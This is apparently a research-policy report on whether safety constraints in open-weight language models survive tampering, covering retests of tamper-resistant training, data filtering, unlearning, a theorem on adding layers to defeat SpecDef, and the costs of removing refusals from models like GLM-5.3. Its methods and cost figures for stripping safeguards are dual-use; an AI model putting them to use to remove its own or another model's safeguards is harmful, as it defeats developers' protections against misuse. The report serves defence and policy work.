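Part of this gap comes from the units, because a training step usually uses several examples. Training on 10,000 examples takes 1,250 steps at eight examples per step, the batch size that Zloczower and colleagues used, and about 156 steps at 64 per step. A defence that withstands 10,000 examples may therefore have withstood only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues leave out this distinction when they cite the review as contrasting thousands of steps with several hundred.

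The rest of the gap is real. TAR's inventors, for example, reduced their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds after correcting their tests. Inventors also tend to test a narrow range of attacks. Of the 28 biology attacks in TAR's first version, 20 were variations on one approach using the same text. Only two used low-rank adaptation, so their success hardly affected the average.

Developers of different defences also measure different things. Hossain and colleagues compared the tests behind four earlier defences and found that each used a different selection from six common measures of safety or ability. Only MMLU, a test of general knowledge, appeared in more than one selection. Developers who choose their own measures can easily pick ones that favour their defence, even without meaning to mislead.

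Several hundred steps is also a very small obstacle. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 steps on a fairly small model cost about $200, so 500 steps would cost about $10. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of whether larger models also need more steps.

### How the inventors responded

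Qi and colleagues discussed the retests with the inventors of TAR and RepNoise and checked with them that the reconstructed attacks were faithful. TAR's inventors asked for a test of their second version, which had fixed the weakness to chat formatting. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* still says progress is "tractable" and calls TAR the first method to hold up under the tests its inventors considered. That claim is defensible because it specifies the tests, although TAR did not pass all of them.

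RepNoise's inventors had already warned that high learning rates could defeat it. Domenic Rosati, first author of the RepNoise paper, has since become one of the field's harsher critics. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Rosati and others showed that existing defences also perform poorly when an attacker trains the model on human preferences instead of example replies.

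In October 2026 Rosati went further and questioned the reasoning behind RepNoise. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define a guarantee of resistance as a number *B* such that

*B* ≤ min over all attacks *A* in a stated family of *τ*(*θ*; *A*)

Here *τ*(*θ*; *A*) is the number of training steps that attack *A* needs to bring the harmful loss down to a chosen level, starting from the released weights *θ*. The guarantee must hold for the fastest attack in the family. The researchers prove that removing harmful information can't provide such a guarantee by itself. They construct a model whose activations contain no information about the correct answers, yet one training step restores that information.

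The reason is that two sets of weights can produce identical answers and still learn at very different speeds, which is the property behind SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a guarantee also needs some limit on how fast an attack can proceed. Their result shows that a developer can't infer slow recovery from information removal, but not that removal is useless.

Qi and colleagues do expect some defences to make attacks harder in some cases, and they think the methods could improve.

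### Limits of the independent tests

All the defended models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to tamper with as their 8-billion-parameter relatives, but neither had a special defence. It is unknown whether a defence would work better or worse in a model as large as GLM-5.3.

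The comparison can also be unfair to the defender. When Hossain and colleagues built defences themselves, they mostly used the settings from the original papers, while the attacker got 40 attempts to find good settings. The experiment with the weaker attack shows that tuning can matter. A rebuilt defence may also fail because of a mistake in rebuilding it, though this can't explain the failures of models that the defences' inventors published.

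Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with a single set of harmful examples. Because Qi and colleagues' results varied so much between runs, individual figures from these curves could change noticeably if the attacks were repeated. The consistent rise across 72 runs is much stronger evidence than any single figure.

Some testers also have ties to the defences they test. Stephen Casper co-wrote both TamperBench and the paper behind LAT, one of the defences TamperBench tested. LAT did badly, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism.

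None of these tests included PATCHER or SpecDef, so the only figures for those methods still come from their inventors. The tests also didn't involve trying to remove a political constraint from a model trained to keep it.

### What a credible claim should report

Qi and colleagues compare a claim of tamper resistance to the rating of a safe. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't promise that nobody can open the safe, but it does tell a buyer what the testers tried and for how long. Their checklist and the later tests suggest that a developer should report:

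- which attacks the claim covers, including whether it covers refusal editing and other methods that need no retraining
- the most harmful result across repeated runs, with the examples in a different order each time, as well as the average
- results from standard, widely used training programs, with a search over the attacker's settings
- attacks designed for the particular defence by people who know how it works
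- harm and ability throughout the attack, with the training continued well beyond the length used to build the defence
- the same attacks on an undefended copy of the model
- the defended model's ability before any attack, compared with the undefended copy
- the attacker's costs in steps, examples, GPU-hours and dollars
- the size of the model, and any evidence that the result applies to larger ones
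- for a claim that the model has lost dangerous knowledge, tests with several question formats and after training on unrelated material

No developer can test every possible change to a model's weights, so a narrow claim that meets these conditions is more useful than a broad one that doesn't. Tse and colleagues want worst-case tests before release to cover eight kinds of tampering, including compression and merging with other models. They also say auditors need full access to the weights and internal activations.

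Few developers publish even basic tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported deliberately fine-tuning it for harmful behavior before release. They warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that make evaluation results look good.

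## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Dombrowski and colleagues found that a model still has its dangerous knowledge after it loses its refusals. If a model never learned that knowledge, an attacker can make it comply with every request and still get useless answers.

Data filtering aims to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge by leaving that material out of the training text. If it works, editing the model to stop it from refusing doesn't help an attacker, because the edit can't supply facts that the weights don't hold. To get useful answers, the attacker has to find text that contains the missing knowledge and train the model on it, which adds the cost of collecting data to the cost of computing.

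### The Deep Ignorance filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public test of filtering. The team, from AISI, Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (the fragments into which a model splits text). One model learned from unfiltered text and the others from filtered versions.

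The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178, which a Llama model had picked out of 15,231 papers on subjects related to biological threats. In the second, a small classifier decided whether to drop each flagged document. About 92 per cent of documents passed the blocklist and did not need the second stage. A stricter version dropped every flagged document without using the classifier, which removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training text. Filtering added at most 0.83 per cent to the computing used for training.

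The blocklist caught nearly all the relevant documents but also many harmless ones. Llama classified only 11 per cent of about 75,000 web documents flagged by the blocklist as relevant. The blocklist's terms include "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", so the stricter filter must have removed a good deal of ordinary medical text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology. The original test is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a "cloze" version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

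| Training text | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, plus classifier in the last training stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze questions. They stayed well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on the multiple-choice questions, where filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at taking tests. Filtering hardly changed the models' ordinary abilities.

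The unfiltered model was weak because the team trained it only until it passed 50 per cent on the original biology test. They also never turned any of these models into chatbots. The results show that a filter that takes little compute can keep a modest model from learning a subject, but they don't show that this would work for a model like GLM-5.3.

### Ten thousand steps, or about $50

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the excluded subjects. Two passes through the papers totaled 305 million tokens. The training ran for up to 10,000 steps, each using 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing post-training methods.

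Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the biology knowledge they lacked, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations harmful text produces.

This protection costs little to overcome. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a high-end processor, or $50. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say the models resisted that many. The attack used 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Their main results are averages across four attacks, not the results of the most successful one.

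They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. Their attack used a collection that other researchers had already assembled, as part of a project that cost over $200,000, and they suggest that gathering good material could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. This is plausible for a novice, who wouldn't know which papers matter. Data is much less of an obstacle for a trained biologist, because the papers in this collection came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. The attacker's expertise therefore matters far more to how long a filter lasts than to how long a refusal lasts.

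### When the prompt contains the answer

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even when they had it, so the two defences complement each other. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

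O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document can also read it, so the model may add little. That argument is good for a single fact but weaker for a model that can find and combine dozens of papers faster than a novice could understand one. In OpenAI's misuse study of gpt-oss, much of the gain in biology came from giving the model a browser.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, hoping that an attacker would then have to correct the errors as well as supply the missing knowledge. The attempt failed, as the false documents slowed relearning only slightly and often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology taught the models to guess better.

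### Deleting knowledge after training

Unlearning is an alternative to filtering that takes less compute, because a developer can apply it to a finished model. One widely used method, RMU, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces activations resembling random noise, while other text produces the usual ones.

Deleted knowledge usually comes back quickly. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tests a new method alongside RMU and one other on a 7-billion-parameter model. With all three methods, nearly all of the lost performance on WMDP-Bio returned after 200 steps of further training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that even harmless examples that don't overlap with the deleted content can lead a model to recover it, so the facts must still have been in the weights.

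*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compares models that have unlearned a text with a model that never saw it. The paper retrained the unlearned models on a tenth of the deleted text and measured how easily the rest could be extracted. Little could be extracted at any point from the model that had never seen the text. Extraction became easier again for several unlearned models, especially with RMU, but the best version of the paper's new method stayed close to the model that had never seen the text.

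The strongest evidence on the other side is in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which used a method called JensUn to delete facts about five topics from a model. The researchers then retrained the model on two of the topics and asked it about the other three. The model answered 5 per cent of the questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 15 per cent after 1,000. This is a fair test of whether the facts survived, because the retraining never mentioned them. But deleting facts about five topics is a much smaller job than deleting a branch of biology, and the results come from the method's own developers.

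### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text and misses dangerous sentences in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The figure was about one-thirtieth for document filtering.

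The 7,000 figure measures how little the model learned, not the effort an attack requires. Teaching the model afterwards takes far less than that figure suggests. To bring the largest models up to the level of unfiltered ones, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The document-filtering result is well below the tenfold advantage over post-training methods that O'Brien and colleagues reported.

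*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the comparison and found a smaller benefit. In models with about a billion parameters, undoing token filtering took 2.2 times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. The paper also introduces a method in which, after every 50 ordinary pre-training steps on filtered text, the developer takes one step in the opposite direction on the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. This raised the number of tokens the attacker needed from 0.10 million to 2.09 million, a factor of about 20, with little change in the model's general ability.

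Both of those numbers are very small. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, training a model this small on 2.09 million tokens would cost about four cents. Both are also far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the two papers measured success differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted an attack as successful when the model predicted the text of medical papers as accurately as an unfiltered model trained mostly on web pages. A model can reach that target partly by learning how medical papers are written, but it needs to know the facts to answer biology questions like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

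Several teams have found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered models fell further behind on the excluded subjects as size increased. An attack that trained the models on about half a million tokens also recovered less of the excluded knowledge in the larger ones, partly because they had already trained on more text and the attack added proportionally less to it.

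When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, so that the filter missed the rest, the filtered models learned as much about the excluded subjects as an unfiltered model would with 85 per cent of its training. The figure was 60 per cent for an alternative design that steers each restricted subject into a separate block of weights, which a developer could delete before publishing the model. Nobody has yet shown that this separation survives post-training.

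Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, tested filtering on protein language models, which are trained on protein sequences rather than text. They left viral proteins out of the training data and then tried to restore the lost performance. The cost of doing so rose with model size but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The need for viral protein data gave no protection here, because most of that data is public. They conclude that filtering is "not durable" against an attacker with modest computing power and the right data, though they think the cost could become substantial for much larger models.

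### Filters on released models

Developers already filter the training data of models they release. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples, along with two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left out viral data. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

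It is hard to tell how well these filters work. In 2025 EleutherAI noted in its summary of *Deep Ignorance* that no developer had described how it filtered its data, how much it removed or what effect this had. Casper and colleagues read OpenAI's study as showing that the filter on gpt-oss was ineffective, and suspect that success depends on details developers leave out of their model cards.

In an Anthropic experiment, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered a model's pretraining data, which cut its score on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent without a significant loss elsewhere. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* describes this as a 33 per cent reduction, counting only the score above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The model therefore kept two-thirds of its lead over guessing. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore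 the lost third.

### Safety-focused pretraining

Filtering removes knowledge but doesn't give a model any values. Some researchers have also tried to instil values during pre-training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes scoring the training text on five levels of risk, filtering it, and turning the most harmful documents into examples of requests and refusals, so that the model is trained on refusals long before post-training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) finds that under ordinary use, models were safest when these measures began midway through pre-training.

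Refusals learned this early don't seem to last much longer. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the *Safety Pretraining* project and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones. SafeLM, another model made with safety pretraining, was among those that failed in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small set of documents that a developer can find and remove. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, needs no particular facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Removing toxic text can even backfire, because a model may need to have seen such text to recognise and avoid it. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

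Filtering and refusal training can work together, though, because a filtered model only has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar in order to refuse. After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the models with one form of token filtering refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests no more often.

### Skills that a filter can't isolate

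Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than biology because most of hacking is programming. A developer could drop papers on computer security, as Roland and colleagues did in one experiment, but a model that is good at programming can often find security flaws anyway. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also harming defensive security. The example of GLM-5.3 suggests that it would be difficult, since the model gained its cyber skills in post-training, after any filter on the pre-training text would have been applied.

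A capable model might also learn what its developer filtered out. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some French from phrases scattered through them. They warn that filtering could become less effective again in very large models, which may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Maiwald and colleagues saw a mild version of this in one test. Fine-tuning on permitted, non-viral data closed 63 per cent of the original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though an unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead.

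### Leaving out history

A government that wanted a more durable political constraint could have developers remove events from the training text instead of training models to avoid discussing them. DeepSeek's R1 had evidently learned about the Tiananmen protests, so Perplexity and Microsoft mainly had to get it to answer questions about them. If a model's training text had never mentioned the killings, removing its refusals would produce either a statement that it had no information or an invented answer. If the text had included only the official account, the model would repeat that account.

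This would be hard to do thoroughly. Famous events are mentioned in passing in novels, travel guides and biographies, in every major language. The experiment with half-labelled data shows how much a model can learn from the text a filter misses. A keyword filter would also delete harmless pages about Tiananmen Square as a tourist sight. Token filtering would suit a censor better, because it can cut one sentence from a guidebook and keep the rest.

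Restoring this history should be easier than restoring dangerous biology knowledge, because accounts of the 1989 protests are freely available outside China and selecting them takes no expertise. A user could paste an encyclopedia article into the prompt. But a user who has never heard of the protests has no reason to look for the article.

Omitting knowledge from the training data would also be harder to detect than suppressing it. R1's suppressed knowledge showed up in its written reasoning and when it summarised articles, but a model that never had the knowledge would give no such sign. An auditor could fine-tune the model on unrelated text, a test used in *Deep Ignorance*. If the model then described the event, the developer had only suppressed the knowledge. If it did not, the auditor would still have to work out whether the developer removed the event deliberately or the training text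 never covered it well.

Even thoroughly removing an event from the training data would probably not make a model loyal to the government. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about propensities, the model could still criticise the government over other events. A developer who wanted loyalty would still have to train the model for it, and other people could remove that loyalty with further training.

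## Cost of removal compared with cost of protection

Defences that outsiders have tested make an attack only slightly more expensive. Better methods may add more, but there could be a limit on how much protection a developer can build into weights that somebody else controls. Rosati and colleagues prove one such limit in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the paper that introduced SpecDef.

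### A limit on slowing the attacker down

Their result covers defences that make harmful fine-tuning take more steps. They assume that the attacker has full access to the weights but can't afford to build a comparable model, either by training from scratch or by distillation (training a new model to imitate the old one's answers). They also assume that the model's inputs stay within a fixed range and that the parts of the network other than its weights can't amplify a signal by much. Standard designs roughly meet these conditions.

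A defender could try to trap the model at a point where every small change raises the attacker's loss. Rosati and colleagues dismiss this because such traps are rare in large networks, very hard to find, and escapable with some randomness in training. Increasing the distance to the attacker's goal hasn't worked either, so the remaining option is to raise the curvature of the loss. They prove that, under their assumptions, a defender can raise curvature without limit only through the weights, which the attacker can also change.

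Let *n* be the number of layers and *M* the largest singular value in any of them, meaning the most that any layer can stretch its input. SpecDef makes *M* enormous. The theorem states that, for any whole number *k*, an attacker can build a version of the model that gives the same answers but has a largest singular value of no more than

*M*<sup>1/*k*</sup>

by adding at most (*k* − 1) × *n* layers. The new version is about *k* times larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training works normally once the largest singular value is down to 100. If *M* is 10<sup>6</sup>, the attacker needs *k* = 3. If the defender raises *M* to 10<sup>12</sup>, the attacker needs *k* = 6. The defender has made *M* a million times larger and only doubled the size of the attacker's model.

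Rosati and colleagues tested how many extra layers were needed to make training work again on an 8-billion-parameter Llama with one layer protected by SpecDef. One extra layer was enough when SpecDef had enlarged the protected layer's strongest components by a factor of 100,000, and three were needed when the factor was one billion.

They also protected every layer of a much smaller model, with 360 million parameters. The attacker's model had to be about four times larger at a factor of 100,000 and ten times larger at ten million. This size grew faster than the simple formula predicts because moderately large values compound across many layers. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Without SpecDef, ten steps had been enough to undo this model's refusals. If ten steps were still enough, the attack would take 75 seconds instead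 of 27.

The same increase would matter more for a large model. A version of GLM-5.3 six times its normal size would have about 4.5 trillion parameters, and few people could train it, but a government or a large company could. Rosati and colleagues say that such costs would not stop a state that wanted to develop weapons.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem puts an upper limit on how durable one class of defence can be, but it doesn't show that every defence must fail. Rosati and colleagues think that slowing convergence could prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money. Against stronger attackers, they suggest looking at hardware attestation, in which a chip proves that it is running approved software, and functional encryption, which lets a computer obtain particular results from encrypted data without revealing the rest. They also mention model compilation,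 which could mean distributing a model as a finished program instead of editable weights. All three would probably work by restricting what people can do with a model's weights, which would make the model less open.

Data filtering is a harder case, because a filtered model lacks knowledge and may really be further from the attacker's goal. In their October 2026 paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues tested one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled some of its weights without changing its answers, then trained it on biology questions for 293 steps. It reached 69.3 per cent on the questions it was training on, compared with 58.5 per cent without rescaling and 68.9 per cent for the unfiltered model. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. The number of steps a model needs to relearn a subject is therefore poor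 evidence of how much it knew.

On questions outside the training set, rescaling closed only part of the gap, with the filtered model scoring 54.0 per cent and the unfiltered one 60.0. Rosati and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the filtered model's resistance simply an artifact, though they ran each attack only three times and the results varied by several points. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that filtering can still slow an attack. Rescaling also doesn't give the attacker the missing papers, which O'Brien and colleagues expected to be the more expensive part.

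A defence against fine-tuning does not make other methods more expensive. If a developer made fine-tuning a hundred times more expensive but refusal editing still cost $4,400, an attacker could remove the constraint for $4,400. Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try methods like editing before fine-tuning because they are cheaper.

### Sharing the cost of one removal

Someone has to remove a constraint only once, and others can then copy the modified model at almost no cost. If *N* people use a model whose constraint cost *C* to remove, the average removal cost per user is *C*/*N*.

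By Vonk's account of Anthropic's analysis, removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost about $4,400. With 10,000 users, an illustrative number, the average is

$4,400 / 10,000 = $0.44

For scale, *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* gives 94,403 downloads of the original model by 2 September, five days after its release. Now suppose that a defence had made removal a hundred times more expensive. The average becomes

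$440,000 / 10,000 = $44

This multiplier is also illustrative, and generous. Rosati and colleagues retrained both ordinary and protected models on biology. At the fastest setting they tried, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored above 60 per cent after 10 steps, and a TAR model did so after 66 steps. That is less than a sevenfold increase, and it is partly because the TAR model started from a lower score.

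An average of $44 would hardly discourage anyone with a serious purpose, but the cost is not shared evenly. A hobbyist who posts a modified model for free pays all of *C*, and everyone else pays none of it. Many hobbyists could afford $4,400, but very few could afford $440,000. A seller can recover the money from customers, but at $20 of profit per customer, it would need 22,000 customers to break even at the higher cost, compared with 220 at the lower one.

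A much higher *C* would therefore change who removes constraints. Those still able to pay would mostly be governments, large companies and rich criminal groups, and some of them would rather keep an unconstrained model to themselves. So a strong defence could reduce *N* as well as raise *C*, but a single leak or generous donor would undo this benefit by making the model available to everyone.

### When a higher cost still helps

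Whoever first removes a model's constraints has to bear the full cost, and a defence that makes removal more expensive also makes it slower. On 20 processors, 2,200 GPU-hours takes less than five days. A hundred times as much would take about 15 months, by which time newer models would probably have overtaken the attacked model. That delay could be valuable. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a similar head start, as Fasano and colleagues describe. But a company with 2,000 processors could finish the larger job in less than five days, so a developer that relies on delay has to assume that nobody with a large cluster wants the model.

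Unskilled people are the easiest to stop and benefit most from copying. A defence that takes expert knowledge to defeat will keep novices out only until an expert posts a copy of the model with the constraint removed. Takedowns make that copy harder to find. They are more useful when the constraint was expensive to remove, because if removal costs $4,400, somebody will soon repeat it to replace a deleted copy.

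Tamper-resistant training can still keep a hospital from accidentally removing a model's constraints when it fine-tunes the model on its own records, even if other people have already posted copies without those constraints. Preventing such accidents is the strongest economic case for this training, and it doesn't require the defence to withstand an expert.

Removing the constraints from one version of a model also doesn't remove them from the next. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 73 days after it released GLM-5.2. At that pace, there would be five versions a year, and removing the constraints from all of them would cost $22,000 at $4,400 each, or $2.2 million with the defence that raises the cost a hundredfold. Spread over 10,000 users, that is $2.20 or $220 per user a year.

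These figures probably overstate the burden. Teams get better with practice, which is why Anthropic estimated only $1,200 for an experienced one. Users can also skip versions, since last year's unconstrained model still works. Frequent releases help most when each model is much more capable than the last, but people will also pay the most to remove the constraints from those models.

### The cost of running a large model

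Copying divides the cost of removal among users but does not divide the cost of running the model. If *R* is what one user spends on running it, the total cost per user is

*C*/*N* + *R*

and for a large model *R* is usually the bigger part. Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2, with about 744 billion parameters, needs a cluster of professional processors or a workstation with a great deal of memory. The model uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text, which saves arithmetic. But it may need any of the others for the next fragment, so the computer has to keep all of them within reach.

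The full GLM-5.3 takes up 1,508 gigabytes, so holding it would require at least 19 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At the $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures, those GPUs would cost $38 an hour, which would exceed the $4,400 spent on removing the refusals in less than five days. KIberblick puts the minimum for a compressed copy at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle "brutal". Three of the same GPUs could hold that copy for $6 an hour, so a month of continuous use would cost about as much as the removal. Both hourly figures are low because a model needs extra memory while it runs.

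Someone who spends a little over €10,000 on a machine to run the compressed copy will hardly notice an extra 44 cents, or even $44. Model size does seem to affect what people download. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters and a standard licence, had 441,348 downloads by 2 September, nearly five times as many as the full model.

Size is a weaker barrier when someone else runs the model. A hosting company can share one set of processors among many customers, who each pay only for the time they use. The computing for the browser-exploit session that Vonk describes cost $20.40. The hundredfold defence would add about twice that to each user's costs. Large open models can also be cheaper than their competitors. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

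If the price of a GPU-hour halves, so do the computing costs of removing a constraint and running the model. More people can then afford to run it. If *N* doubles as a result, *C*/*N* falls from 44 cents to 11. Salaries don't fall with the price of processors, so skilled labour becomes a larger share of the cost of removal.

Cheaper computing also weakens a defence that the developer can no longer strengthen. If computing prices halved every two years, an assumption chosen only for illustration, a hundredfold increase in the cost of removal would be cancelled after between six and seven halvings, or about 13 years. Better removal methods could cancel it much sooner if the trend described in *Badllama 3* continues. Unlike cheaper computing, they lower the cost of removal without lowering the cost of running the model.

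### Three kinds of protection compared

The removal costs below come from models of very different sizes, so they can't be used to rank the methods. For filtering, "removal" means teaching the model what the filter kept out.

| | Refusal training | Tamper-resistant training | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer | One hour for a 1.5-billion-parameter model; unknown for large models | TAR: 2.5 hours for the same small model. SpecDef: seconds. TAR on large models: unknown | At most 0.83% more computing, but only when training from scratch |
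| Utility lost | Some refusals of harmless requests; effect on benchmark scores unknown | TAR for knowledge: 7.5 to 12.6 points of general knowledge. SpecDef: about 1 point, but harmless fine-tuning fails | Under 2 points of general knowledge |
| Cost of removal | Under $5 for 70 billion parameters; about $4,400 for GLM-5.3 | TAR: 66 steps in one test, probably a few dollars. Large models: unknown | About $50 of computing for 6.9 billion parameters, plus perhaps tens of thousands of dollars for data. Large models: unknown |
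| Quality of evidence | Strong: many teams, many models and public cases | Fair for TAR: several independent tests, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Weak for SpecDef: its inventors' tests only | Moderate: several teams, but small models and disagreement about durability |

Refusal training is easy to justify even though it takes little effort to remove, because it has little downside and works on everyone who uses the model as released. Filtering reduces the model's ability only a little relative to the protection it gives, provided the dangerous subject is narrow enough to filter. TAR is the hardest to justify for a general-purpose model, because it makes the model somewhat less capable for every user and delays a determined attacker very little. A developer might still accept that loss of ability in a specialised model where accidental damage is the main worry.

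The unknown entries are for the models that matter most. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 suggests that one measurement on a very large model costs a few thousand dollars plus staff time. A developer that spent millions on training could afford to repeat the measurement for each protection it added and publish the removal cost with the model's benchmark scores.

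## What the evidence implies for rules on open release

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights should assume that somebody will soon remove its refusals. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, and a start-up was selling a version without most of them three days after the model's release. OpenAI planned for the same outcome when it tested a copy of gpt-oss that didn't refuse. Some opponents of restrictions agree. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the guardrails on open models "ineffective and easy-to-remove" but thinks that trying to keep such models from criminals is hopeless.

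People who agree on how long value constraints last can still disagree about rules for open release, because the constraints affect only what a model will do when asked. The resulting harm also depends on what attackers could do without the model, how much defenders gain from it, and whether the capability would stay unavailable if one developer withheld it.

If the developer filtered the training data, an assessor should also try to train the missing material back in, using the data and money a plausible attacker would have.

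### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The US government used this idea in its main study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, first asked for public comments, as described in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). Its July 2024 report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time and recommended that the government keep monitoring the models so that it could act if the evidence changed. That conclusion is now dated, because it came two years before GLM-5.3.

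The second term in the formula causes most of the trouble, because nearly every release looks safe when a developer compares its model with the best open model already available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten releases raises expected harm by 5 per cent over the one before. Together they raise it by 63 per cent (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), though no single release adds much. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its study of gpt-oss. A regulator could avoid it by comparing each model with those available on a fixed date as well as with its latest competitor.

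Some steps are also large. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench in under three months, so its release would have looked significant by either comparison.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Hosted models are another possible baseline, since publishing the weights may add little if a criminal can already rent an equally capable model. Several groups have estimated how long open models take to catch up. AISI found that on short cyber tasks GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. Sebastian Raschka calculated the lag from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

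| Source | Date | Open models | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber skills | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Combined measure | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Leading open models | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
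| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General benchmarks | About 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests, so differences between the table's rows are weak evidence of a trend. AISI's two figures are the best evidence that the gap has narrowed. AISI warned that its 2026 result didn't predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps that closed models had made in April. By the end of September, Anthropic had rated GLM-5.3 almost level with one of those closed models, Claude Mythos Preview.

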